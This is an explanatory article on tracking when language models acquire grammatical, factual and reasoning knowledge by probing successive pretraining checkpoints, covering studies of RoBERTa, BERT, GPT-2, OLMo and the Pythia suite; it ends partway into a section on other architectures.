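# Probing across pretraining time: tracking when language models acquire knowledge

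## How a language model is tested at successive points in its training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in text. During pretraining, the long first phase of its training, the network processes a large body of text and predicts either the next word or a word that the training program has blanked out. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct words become slightly more probable. The model gets no explicit instruction in grammar or geography, but by the end of training it assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and can often supply a president's birthplace.

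Probing across pretraining time shows when a language model acquires an ability. Researchers save copies of the model while it trains, give every copy the same test, and use the scores to see when the model learned the ability. Liu, Wang and colleagues used this method in *Probing Across Time* (2021) to test one model for many kinds of knowledge. Choshen and colleagues used it in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) to compare the order in which many models learn parts of grammar.

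Testing only the finished model takes less work, and much research stops there. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses the more scientific question of why the model came to behave as it does. Researchers can study a finished model to ask why it gave a certain answer to a certain input, but the final parameters alone do not show how training led to that behavior. One of the paper's examples is the selective neuron, a unit that responds to a single class of input. Such neurons seemed a promising way to interpret a network until experiments found that they harm its performance. Studying training then showed that they are left over from its early stages. Biderman and colleagues also present objections to their view. Engineers have improved models for years by trial and benchmark, without a theory of training, and some researchers think networks are too complex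 for one. A learning curve only describes training, so it falls short of the theories Biderman and colleagues want, which would predict the course of training and let developers change it.

### Saved copies

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. A training run lasts weeks or months, so developers save checkpoints to be able to resume from the last copy if a machine fails. Most developers publish only the final checkpoint. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM360* that this leaves outsiders to work with the finished model or train their own from scratch.

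A few groups now publish the whole series of checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every size is trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between small and large models cannot come from the data. The first checkpoint is the untrained network, and the next ten are from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. From step 1,000 there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This schedule limits what researchers can find, because there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when a model processes about a billion tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes later additions to the suite, a 14-million-parameter version and nine further training runs from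 different random starting values, which let researchers check whether a result comes from the model's design or from chance in a single run.

The LLM360 project released 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter English model, and 143 of CrystalCoder, a model of the same size for English and code. *LLM360 K2* (2025) added a fully open model with 65 billion parameters. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, released hundreds of checkpoints of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, together with the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

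Test scores are harder to interpret for newer models whose training data changes between stages. Olmo 3 is first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens that its developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion tokens (for the 7-billion-parameter model) or 100 billion (for the larger one) to help it handle long documents. If an arithmetic score jumps at the start of the second stage, the change of data is the likely cause, so the jump is weak evidence of when a model would learn arithmetic from a steady mixture.

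### Two families of probe

A probe tests what a model has learned without training the model further. There are two kinds of probes, depending on whether the researcher trains anything else.

A trained-classifier probe works on the model's hidden states. As a sentence passes through the network, each layer computes a list of numbers for each word, and that list is the word's hidden state at that layer. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters there are 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per list. The numbers carry no labels, so a researcher who wants to know whether they contain parts of speech has to build a reader for them. Take the sentence "I'm staying away from the stock". A linguist has marked "I" as a pronoun, "staying" as a verb, "stock" as a noun. The researcher freezes the model, collects the hidden states *h* of many such words, and trains a linear classifier on them:

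p(tag | h) = softmax(A·h + b)

For each tag, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Only the classifier's parameters, A and b, change during this training. The probe's score is the classifier's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. If the score is high, the hidden states contain the part of speech in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

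A behavioural probe adds nothing to the model and uses only the model's own probabilities. Grammar is usually tested with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) provides 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, with each set testing one grammatical contrast. Its generator fills templates written by linguists with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Pairing matters because probability alone is a poor measure of grammar, since long or odd sentences are improbable even when they are grammatical. The generator produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd.

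To calculate the probability of a sentence under a model that predicts the next word, researchers multiply the probabilities the model gives each word, given the words before it. This doesn't work for a model that fills in blanks, so they blank out each word in turn and average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the missing words.

Researchers test factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts. They give the model "Barack Obama was born in ___" and check whether its most probable word is "Honolulu". Guessing scores almost nothing on this test, compared with 50% on minimal pairs, because the model must rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary. A model that ranks "Honolulu" second gets the same zero as one that ranks it ten-thousandth, so the score can stay flat for a long time while the right answer moves up the ranking.

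### From a curve to a date

The researcher runs the probe on every checkpoint, using the same test items each time. If the probe is a trained classifier, the researcher trains a new one for each checkpoint, because the model's hidden states change during training. Plotting the scores against training steps or the amount of text seen gives a learning curve.

The curve usually wobbles, and it rarely has one obvious point at which learning happened, so the researcher must choose a rule. Let s(t) be the score at checkpoint t, and S the best score that the same model reaches at any checkpoint. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, define the two common rules:

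- Relative threshold: the first t at which s(t) ≥ α·S, for a fixed share α such as 0.9.
- Absolute threshold: the first t at which s(t) ≥ θ, for a fixed score θ such as 80%, the same for every model.

Suppose two models take a two-choice test on which guessing earns 50%. Model A peaks at 60% and model B at 90%.

| Rule | Score A must reach | Score B must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the model's best score | 54% | 81% |
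| Absolute threshold of 80% | 80% (never reached) | 80% |
| 97% of the model's best score | 58.2% | 87.3% |
| 97% of the improvement over chance | 59.7% | 88.8% |

Under the 90% relative rule, A counts as having acquired the skill when it scores 54%, four points above chance. On a test of 100 questions, guessing gets 54 or more right about a quarter of the time, so with dozens of checkpoints an early one is likely to reach the threshold by luck. The problem is worse for a model that peaks at 55%, because its threshold is 49.5%, which an untrained network can be expected to pass at step 0. Under the absolute rule, A never acquires the skill, which seems the better description.

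The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold can change a study's conclusion. Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by when each of their models acquired them and compared the rankings between models, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The average agreement was 0.86 with an absolute threshold of 50% but 0.53 with a relative threshold of 50%. They suspect this is because, as in the example, a weak model can meet a relative threshold early without any real competence. To guard against fluctuating scores, they also tried an absolute threshold of 80% that the score had to hold for three consecutive checkpoints, and agreement stayed high, at 0.79.

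Absolute thresholds also have drawbacks. The chosen figure is arbitrary, and a score of 80% means less on a test where guessing earns half the marks than on one where it earns none. Skills that a model never acquires have no date, so Liu and colleagues put them all in one group at the end of the ranking. Within a single model, a relative threshold is a reasonable way to find when progress on a test was nearly over, but it doesn't show whether the model ended up performing well.

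The last two rows of the table, "97% of the best score" and "97% of the improvement", set different thresholds. The improvement is measured from the starting level c, which here is chance, so the rule becomes s(t) ≥ c + α·(S − c). For A that is 50 + 0.97 × 10 = 59.7%, compared with 58.2% for 97% of the best score. Learning curves flatten near the top, so gaining the extra 1.5 points can take many thousands of training steps. The 2021 study by Liu and colleagues uses both phrasings.

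### What a classifier's score can mean

A trained-classifier probe has a weakness that changing the threshold can't fix, because the classifier itself learns. When it labels parts of speech correctly, the hidden states may contain parts of speech, or they may only identify the word, while the classifier has memorised that "stock" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probing classifier memorises. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a classifier can only succeed by memorising the tags. On hidden states from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear classifier scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A classifier with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The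 two did almost equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score from memory. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores selectivity, and prefer probes with high selectivity.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task, can rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second on parts of speech (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points to 31.4). Comparisons between checkpoints have the same problem, because a rise in accuracy could mean that the hidden states have come to identify words more clearly.

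Some researchers dispute that random tags are the right control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language does not. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, which penalises probes that need a lot of effort to reach their score.

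Most studies rely on baselines, which are scores a model can reach without the knowledge being tested. Random guessing is the simplest. A classifier trained on random vectors, one per word, shows what memorising alone achieves. A checkpoint series also includes the untrained network at step 0, which can serve as another baseline. Behavioural probes need baselines too. Warstadt and colleagues ran BLiMP on an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of sequences of up to five words. It got 61.2% overall and 79.5% on irregular verb forms, where the much stronger GPT-2 got 84.1%. A model can evidently get many of the irregular-verb pairs right by remembering little more than common phrases.

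Doubts about classifiers go back to the start of this line of work. In *Language Models Learn POS First* (2018), Saphra and Lopez asked when a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, learns to represent parts of speech. They trained separate networks to label words, then measured how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with those of the labelling networks as the language model trained. The correlation for part of speech was high almost at once and soon levelled off, while the correlation for topic (which Wikipedia article the text came from) kept rising throughout training.

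In a longer paper, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), Saphra and Lopez tried classifiers on the same kind of network. The classifiers' results barely changed during training, although the model changed a great deal, and they concluded that classifiers were "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". That may be too harsh, because they took their first measurement only after a full pass through 227 million tokens, when the network may have had little left to learn about parts of speech. Later studies returned to classifiers, using simple linear ones and more closely spaced early checkpoints. Liu and colleagues (2021) also ran BLiMP, which uses no classifier, so a rise in its scores cannot be due to a classifier memorizing.

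## One model tested on many kinds of knowledge

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu and colleagues tested the checkpoints of a single model on grammar, facts, commonsense and reasoning, which put all four on one timeline. They chose RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, in its "base" size of 125 million parameters. They needed checkpoints from the whole of training, so they trained their own copy from scratch on 205 GB of books, news, web pages, stories and Wikipedia, about 46 billion tokens. The run lasted one million steps, almost three passes through the text, and produced 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones in the first 12,800. The team shuffled the text before each pass because a long stretch of encyclopedia articles could otherwise have made the fact scores jump at an arbitrary point.

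The tests came from five existing packages:

| Package | Knowledge | How the test works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Linguistic | A linear classifier labels words, or pairs of words, from the hidden states | "stock" is a noun |
| BLiMP | Linguistic | The model scores a minimal pair | "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle" |
| LAMA | Facts and some commonsense | The model fills a blank from its whole vocabulary | "You can use ___ to bathe your dog" (shampoo) |
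| CAT | Commonsense | The model scores two or more sentences | "Money can be used for buying cars" against "buying stars" |
| oLMpics | Reasoning | The model fills a blank from two to five options | "A chicken ___ has horns" (never) |

LKT (linguistic knowledge and transferability) is the only package that trains a classifier. As baselines, the team trained the same classifier on random vectors and on GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so a score above the GloVe baseline suggests that RoBERTa is using context. The team also tested the official finished RoBERTa to check that their copy had trained properly. The two models scored similarly on most LKT tasks, but the copy did noticeably worse on some fact and commonsense tests. The team suspects that the copy's smaller batches and a substituted news collection caused the gap.

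### The order in which RoBERTa learned

Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned when the model reached 97% of its best score on it. The LKT average reached that level within the first 20% of training (200,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens), with little difference between tasks. BLiMP took 36% of training on average, and its tasks varied more. The model learned irregular verb forms and agreement ("these casseroles disgust", not "disgusts") at least as fast as the LKT tasks. It was slower to learn contrasts that depend on the structure of the whole sentence, such as between "Brett knew what many waiters find" and the ungrammatical "Brett knew that many waiters find".

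The model learned facts and commonsense later, needing more than half of training for most of the tests in LAMA and CAT, and its scores on them were less steady. Scores climbed slowly throughout training on prompts built from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The model learned little of the information in Google-RE, which covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. Scores fluctuated or even fell on a test of arguments and on Winograd sentences, where the model has to work out, for example, whether the fish or the worm was hungry. In their slides on the study, Liu and colleagues summarize the order as linguistic knowledge first, then facts and commonsense at about the same level, with reasoning far behind.

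The late dates are less reliable than the early ones. The model's average on LAMA never reached 20%, and its best score on the argument test was around 55%, where chance is 50%. With a peak that low, a checkpoint may reach a relative threshold mostly by luck. A safer reading of the LAMA curves is that the model was still learning facts late in training and had learned rather few by the end.

### The reasoning tests

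RoBERTa did not learn to solve most of the reasoning tests. In Object Comparison, it chooses "larger" or "smaller" for pairs of things such as an airplane and a house, and it did no better than guessing. In Antonym Negation, it should prefer "not" to "really" in "It was ___ hot, it was really cold". Its score on this test rose quickly, fell through the rest of the first half of training, and started to rise again toward the end. It improved most clearly on Taxonomy Conjunction, where it has to find the category that a ferry and a floatplane share. It also improved slightly at comparing three ages.

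The strangest curve is for Always-Never, in which the model picks "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". The untrained network got the best score, and training mostly made it worse. In *oLMpics* (2019), the paper that introduced the test, guessing earns 20%, always giving the most common answer earns 35.5%, and the official fully trained RoBERTa-base gets 15%. An untrained network that happens to favour one option can therefore beat a trained one without having the knowledge being tested, which may explain the curve. Under a 97% relative threshold, the model counts as having acquired this skill at step 0.

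A low score may also come from the wording of a test, as both *oLMpics* and *Life after BERT* (2022) point out, so failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Model size also affected scores. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, got 84% on comparing objects and 98% on comparing two people's ages, while the base version got 50% and 68%. Even the large model's success was fragile. It got 76% when the sentence gave birth years instead of ages, but only 12% when the researchers put typical ages into the birth-year sentence. It seemed to ignore the words and compare the numbers as if they were ages.

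The reasoning result therefore describes a small model from 2021 and does not carry over to current ones. In the 2026 study of 91 tasks by a different team, also Liu and colleagues, even fairly small open models learned logic and multi-step arithmetic during pretraining.

### Why the classifier was linear

The early LKT dates depend on the choice of classifier. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues tried a more powerful classifier, with an extra layer between the hidden states and the labels. Even on the untrained network, it scored much higher than the linear one, in some cases close to the highest score of all.

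As in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the extra layer makes it easier to memorise which words are nouns, and even an untrained network gives each word a distinct list of numbers. The learning curve therefore starts near the top and has little room to rise. Judging by that curve, the model would already know parts of speech at step 0, and we couldn't use the curve to explain why later checkpoints do better on practical tasks.

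*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that a network's hidden states cannot contain more information than the sentence they are computed from, and the pilot is consistent with this. Training can still rearrange that information so that a simple classifier can use it. Liu and colleagues therefore count something as knowledge only if it is easy to extract. Their 20% figure is the point at which a weighted sum could recover most of the linguistic labels, and a different classifier could give a different figure. The BLiMP scores, which don't depend on a classifier, also show that the model learns much of grammar early.

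### Changing the training text

To see whether the order depended on the training text, the team trained RoBERTa three more times, on 12 GB of Wikipedia, news or stories. Linguistic knowledge came first in all three runs. The choice of text most affected how the model learned facts, which it did very slowly from stories. It learned them faster from Wikipedia than from news, but the three main fact tests are drawn from Wikipedia, so this advantage may come only from training on the source of the questions. The model trained on stories also did worst on most commonsense tests, which is more surprising because researchers often use stories to study commonsense.

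LKT scores varied less between the three corpora than BLiMP scores did. Liu and colleagues think this is because the LKT classifier gets extra training on labelled sentences, which can make up for some of what the model didn't learn. If so, probes that train a classifier will tend to understate differences between models.

The team also compared training on 4 GB of Wikipedia, the full 12 GB, and a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories. Going from 4 to 12 GB made no substantial difference, even on facts from Wikipedia. The mixture generally led to faster learning and better final scores on every package. Liu and colleagues conclude that diversity may matter more than quantity. The evidence is suggestive, but the 36 GB corpus was both larger and more varied than the others, and they didn't compare it with a 36 GB corpus of a single kind, though they had enough news text to make one.

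### Fine-tuning the checkpoints

Developers usually adapted a model like RoBERTa to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of their checkpoints on eight benchmarks to see how much pretraining each benchmark required.

On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, it reached 97% of its best result after 16% of pretraining. On SST-2, where it judges whether a film review is positive, this took 32%. CoLA was faster than both LKT (20%) and BLiMP (36%). SST-2 was faster than BLiMP but slower than LKT, although the paper describes it as faster than both.

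The benchmarks that need more commonsense needed more pretraining, as the probes had suggested. The team compared two pairs of benchmarks with matching formats. ReCoRD and SQuAD both test question answering, but ReCoRD relies more on commonsense and needed more pretraining. WNLI and MNLI both test whether one sentence follows from another, and WNLI likewise needed more. The ReCoRD result is the better evidence, since WNLI accuracy never got far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results on MNLI fell toward the end of pretraining, so the last checkpoint wasn't always the best one to fine-tune. However, the team used the same fine-tuning settings for every checkpoint, and some checkpoints might have done better with different settings.

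### A disagreement about facts

The team studied one small model and ran the main setting only once. The corpus experiments add five runs, but each used different text, so they can't show how much a learning curve would change if only the random starting values changed.

A year earlier, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) had reached a different conclusion about facts in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*. They tracked ALBERT, a compact 12-million-parameter model whose layers all share the same weights, as they trained it for a million steps on 16 GB of Wikipedia and books. They first tested which words the model could fill in. It learned determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally names. It tended to learn common words earlier, but frequency only partly explained the order. The model didn't clearly learn words ranked around 300th in frequency before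 words ranked around 1,550th.

Chiang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on two syntactic tasks and two semantic ones. One of the semantic tasks was semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. Scores on all four tasks rose together. Syntactic scores rose during the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off, while the score for semantic role labelling peaked at around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. Two larger models, BERT and ELECTRA, behaved similarly.

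ALBERT's knowledge of facts was less stable. At 200,000 steps, it correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after ___", but at 500,000 and one million steps it answered "him". However, it correctly named the maker of the Nokia Lumia 800 from 100,000 steps onward. Chiang and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge depends on what it has read recently and that it forgets older material. Researchers later tested such forgetting more directly by planting invented facts in the training text.

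In their abstract, Chiang and colleagues write that linguistic and world knowledge "do not generally improve as pretraining proceeds". Liu and colleagues found that factual and commonsense knowledge does improve, and they attributed the difference to the choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues used part of a single fact collection, T-REx, with prompts such as "The capital of ___ is ___". RoBERTa's T-REx scores levelled off quickly, while its SQuAD and ConceptNet scores kept rising.

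That explanation is plausible, because one model produced both kinds of curve, but it is incomplete. ALBERT had a tenth of RoBERTa's parameters and less than a tenth of its training text, and either difference could make facts harder to retain. Neither study tested the ALBERT checkpoints on SQuAD and ConceptNet prompts, which would be the obvious check. Chiang and colleagues' choice of examples also makes the instability look greater than it was. They picked the relations in their main plot because these behaved differently from one another: the model learned some, never learned others, learned and then lost some, and kept oscillating on the rest. Liu and colleagues plotted an average over many relations, which hides these changes.

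The two studies conflict less than the abstract suggests. Elsewhere in their paper, Chiang and colleagues write that ALBERT generally gains world knowledge as training goes on. Both teams also found that most of the progress on grammar came early. The finding that syntax and semantics rose together doesn't contradict the RoBERTa results, because Liu and colleagues never separated the two.

### Whether the order held in later models

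Unlike the RoBERTa study, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used repeated training runs. It trained classifiers for nine tasks on five runs of BERT, each with different random starting values and lasting two million steps. Many scores were already close to final at the first public checkpoint, step 20,000, so the researchers trained 29 earlier checkpoints for each run.

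Scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and differed little between runs. Part-of-speech labelling passed 90% of its final score within 10,000 steps, while tasks that link words across a sentence took about 100,000. Name recognition kept improving after that. The model learned to recognise numbers and times early, and the later gains came mostly from people and organisations, which are easier to recognise after reading about more of them. This supports the view that models learn grammar before facts, and shows that order within a single task.

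The dates don't transfer from one study to another. Ten thousand steps was 0.5% of the BERT training and about 133 million tokens, compared with 26 billion tokens for LKT in the RoBERTa study. Some of that gap comes from the different thresholds (90% versus 97%), and the tasks and models also differed.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found reasons to distrust a flat curve. Untrained networks already scored above 60 out of 100 on parts of speech and on coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing). The team therefore also used the compactness measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. That measure kept improving after the part-of-speech scores had levelled off, so the model was still reorganising what it had learned.

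Newer work separates grammatical form from the meaning it carries. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) is a benchmark of nine constructions, which are grammatical patterns that have a meaning of their own. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. Given such a sentence, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct follow-up than to the same follow-up with the names swapped. Native speakers agreed with the intended answer on 97% of the items they checked.

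The researchers ran this test and BLiMP on checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. BLiMP scores reached about 80% by around 50 billion tokens and then gained only one or two points. Scores on constructions began to improve at around 10 billion tokens and kept rising until the end of training. RoBERTa reached its BLiMP threshold 36% of the way through training, which corresponds to about 47 billion tokens. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the models, training texts and thresholds all differ.

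OLMo-2 seems to have gone through a stage of using shortcuts after it stopped guessing and before it understood the sentences. Oba and Sugawara swapped the two people in each sentence and asked about both roles, for example who gave a receipt and who received it. A model that always picks the first name gets one question right and the other wrong. This kind of imbalance was small early on, grew during training and then shrank. An average score can therefore rise partly because a model has found a shortcut that works on some of the items.

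By the end of 2025, the largest models could understand at least some of these constructions, and GPT-5 interpreted most of them correctly. The benchmark is in English only. Its questions require the model to connect two sentences, which BLiMP's do not, and that requirement alone could make scores rise later in training.

The late rise is also hard to reconcile with the ALBERT result, in which the semantic tasks improved alongside the syntactic ones. Several of the constructions test much the same thing as semantic role labelling, namely who did what to whom. The type of probe might explain the difference, because a trained classifier may be able to read these roles from the hidden states long before the model uses them in its own predictions. To test this, researchers would have to run both kinds of probe on the same checkpoints.

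## Many models compared on the order in which they learn

The RoBERTa timeline came from one model, so another model might learn the same things in a different order. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen and colleagues tested this possibility for grammar by training several models and running BLiMP on their checkpoints. They concluded that neural language models learn English grammar in much the same order, whatever their size, random starting values or training text.

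### Comparing checkpoints by 67 scores

The team trained a 12-layer GPT-2, four 4-layer GPT-2s that differed only in their starting values, and two versions of TransformerXL, a design that carries information forward from earlier stretches of text. These models learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion words in all. Each checkpoint got a list of 67 accuracies, one for each set of BLiMP pairs:

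v(t) = (a₁(t), a₂(t), …, a₆₇(t))

To compare two checkpoints, the researchers computed the correlation between their lists. A correlation near 1 means that both models have their higher and lower scores on the same sets, even if one scores higher overall. Two models with equal averages can have a low correlation, for example if one is good at verb agreement and the other at questions.

Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so comparing them at the same training step would be misleading. Choshen and colleagues compared them at equal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N words, it is

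perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(word | preceding words))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity can only be compared between models with the same vocabulary. TransformerXL had a different one, so the team compared its curves with the others by eye.

The lists of the four small GPT-2s were uncorrelated before training and highly correlated after 10,000 steps, when the models were still poor at predicting text. At equal perplexity, the correlation between the two GPT-2 sizes was above 0.9. They also tended to pass and fail the same individual pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). TransformerXL followed the same general trends, but it reached only an early stage of learning and never improved on some sets, such as determiner-noun agreement.

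Choshen and colleagues also compared their models with finished ones from other teams and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Surprisingly, their GPT-2s were more similar to an LSTM, an older recurrent design, than to the large official GPT-2. Training text doesn't seem to explain this. The LSTM had learned from Wikipedia and the large GPT-2 from web pages, but when the team trained a small GPT-2 on web pages, the large GPT-2 was still the least similar. Correlations with human accuracy on the same sets were below 0.5.

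### Whether learning has one dimension

Choshen and colleagues describe learning as approximately one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average BLiMP score predicts which parts of grammar it has learned. To test this, they took fixed checkpoints of the larger GPT-2 and compared each with the smaller one throughout its training. The correlation rose until the two averages were about equal, peaked above 0.9, and then fell as the smaller model's average rose above the checkpoint's. A better model therefore seems to have progressed further through the same order of learning.

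The shared order could come from BLiMP itself if some of its sets are easy for any learner. The team checked this by comparing the small GPT-2 with two 5-gram models, which rely on counts of short word sequences. One was trained on the same text as the GPT-2. The correlation was not high when the models' average scores matched, nor did it peak there. The order must then depend partly on something that neural models share and 5-gram models lack. But a 5-gram model cannot use a word more than four places back, so the result doesn't show that every learner able to read whole sentences would follow the same order as neural models.

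*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, provides another test. If learning had exactly one dimension, ranking models by their skill at one kind of grammar would give the same order as ranking them by any other. The review found that such rankings had an average agreement of 0.58 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, the better of two models on one kind of grammar is also better on another about 79% of the time. Skills at different kinds of grammar clearly share a strong common dimension, but a model's average score across them leaves out a good deal about its skill at each.

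### Early shortcuts and falling scores

At the start of training, the small GPT-2's scores resembled those of a unigram model, which uses only each word's frequency, but this resemblance soon faded. Choshen and colleagues also trained two restricted GPT-2s that ignore word order, one averaging over all the preceding words and the other over the last five. Early in training, the normal GPT-2 resembled these two more than it resembled n-gram models, which do use word order. Later it resembled the n-gram models more. It also came to resemble the five-word version much less than the version that averages over all the preceding words, which suggests that it was starting to use longer stretches of text.

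The unigram model's scores also reveal a weakness in BLiMP. It gets 100% on seven of the 67 sets, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. This can happen because some sets repeat the same contrast in every pair. In one set on pronouns, a model can get every pair right by preferring the more common words like "he" to words like "himself". If the grammatical sentence always has the rarer word, the same preference gives a score of 0%. The small GPT-2 began at 0% on three of the sets that the unigram model fails. When its score on such a set rises from 0% to 50%, it may only be losing its preference for common words, without learning the grammar.

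Shared shortcuts can also inflate the correlations. Suppose two models both score 100% on six sets and 0% on three, while their scores on the other 58 are unrelated and vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their correlation would still be about 0.6. The correlation between the two GPT-2 sizes is well above this, at over 0.9, but the correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for outside models may be due in large part to a few extreme sets.

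Choshen and colleagues grouped the learning curves by shape. Some curves rose, some stayed near chance, and some were almost perfect from the start. Others fell, in some cases nearly to zero. Sets that test word forms mostly improved together, to a median of 85%, but few of the other groups matched the categories linguists use. The team looked closely at a few sets that began high and got worse, and found that simple rules could solve some of them. These included the pronoun set and one that only required preferring "not ever" to phrases like "probably ever". They attribute the decline to the model resembling an n-gram model early in training and later relying on other cues.

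### How much depends on the training text

A correlation between lists of scores is only indirect evidence about order, because it doesn't use acquisition dates. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared the dates directly. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different starting values and ran 96 tests every 100 training steps, counting a skill as acquired once its score reached 90% of its final value. On the 64 tests where the models finished above chance, the orders in which two models acquired the skills had an average correlation of 0.74. Almost all of these scores began to rise within the first 300 steps, so skills acquired late were usually learned slowly rather than started late. They could not tell whether the late skills were more complex or just rarer in the training text.

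Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested the effect of a construction's rarity by changing the training text. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times, and picked the nine BLiMP sets on which it scored lowest, all below 50%. For each set they then trained a new model, replacing 1% of the text with documents written by another language model. These documents looked like ordinary news, stories, instructions and so on, and together contained about 3,000 sentences with the target construction.

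Scores improved on eight of the nine sets. The largest gain, from 20.9% to 69.4%, was on a set about "only" and "ever", which contrasts grammatical sentences like "Only a guest who Ann knows has ever complained" with ungrammatical ones like "A guest who only Ann knows has ever complained". On sentences like "It's herself who Ann criticised", the score rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and about 30 examples were enough to raise it to 72.3%. Replacing 1% of the text with untargeted synthetic documents gave no comparable gains, so the synthetic style didn't cause the improvement.

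Two of the eight improved sets stayed below 50%. The ninth, in which a reflexive such as "herself" has to match a subject across a relative clause, fell from 49% to 46%. The "only" set also rose to about 45%, half of the full gain, when the added documents targeted either of two other constructions. Renduchintala and Bhatia report a single score for each condition, so it is hard to tell whether related grammar helped or scores vary a lot between training runs.

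Choshen and colleagues attribute the shared order to an inductive bias, a tendency of the models and their training method to favor some generalizations over others. In their experiments, changing the training text affected the scores more than changing the starting values did, though less as training went on. But all their corpora were in English. If the same constructions are rare in all of them, the models could learn in a similar order because they all saw few examples of those constructions. The text can't be the whole explanation, because a 5-gram model trained on the same text had a different pattern of scores. I therefore think the order comes from both the neural networks and ordinary English text, not from a bias of the networks alone.

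Renduchintala and Bhatia compared final scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether acquisition dates moved. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues measured dates in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), training a 60-million-parameter model three times and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They divided the pairs in each BLiMP set by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. The key phrase is the shortest one containing the contrast and the context needed to judge it. In five of the six sets that met their criteria, the model reached 80% earlier on pairs with phrases it had seen. The delay on the other pairs was longer than random divisions of the same size would explain. However, phrases that appear in the text probably also contain more common words, which could account for some of the delay.

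### The same stages in other architectures

Choshen and colleagues had little evidence about designs other than GPT-2. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analyzed 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A transformer such as GPT-2 has direct access to all the earlier words in its window, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences, rather than testing grammar.

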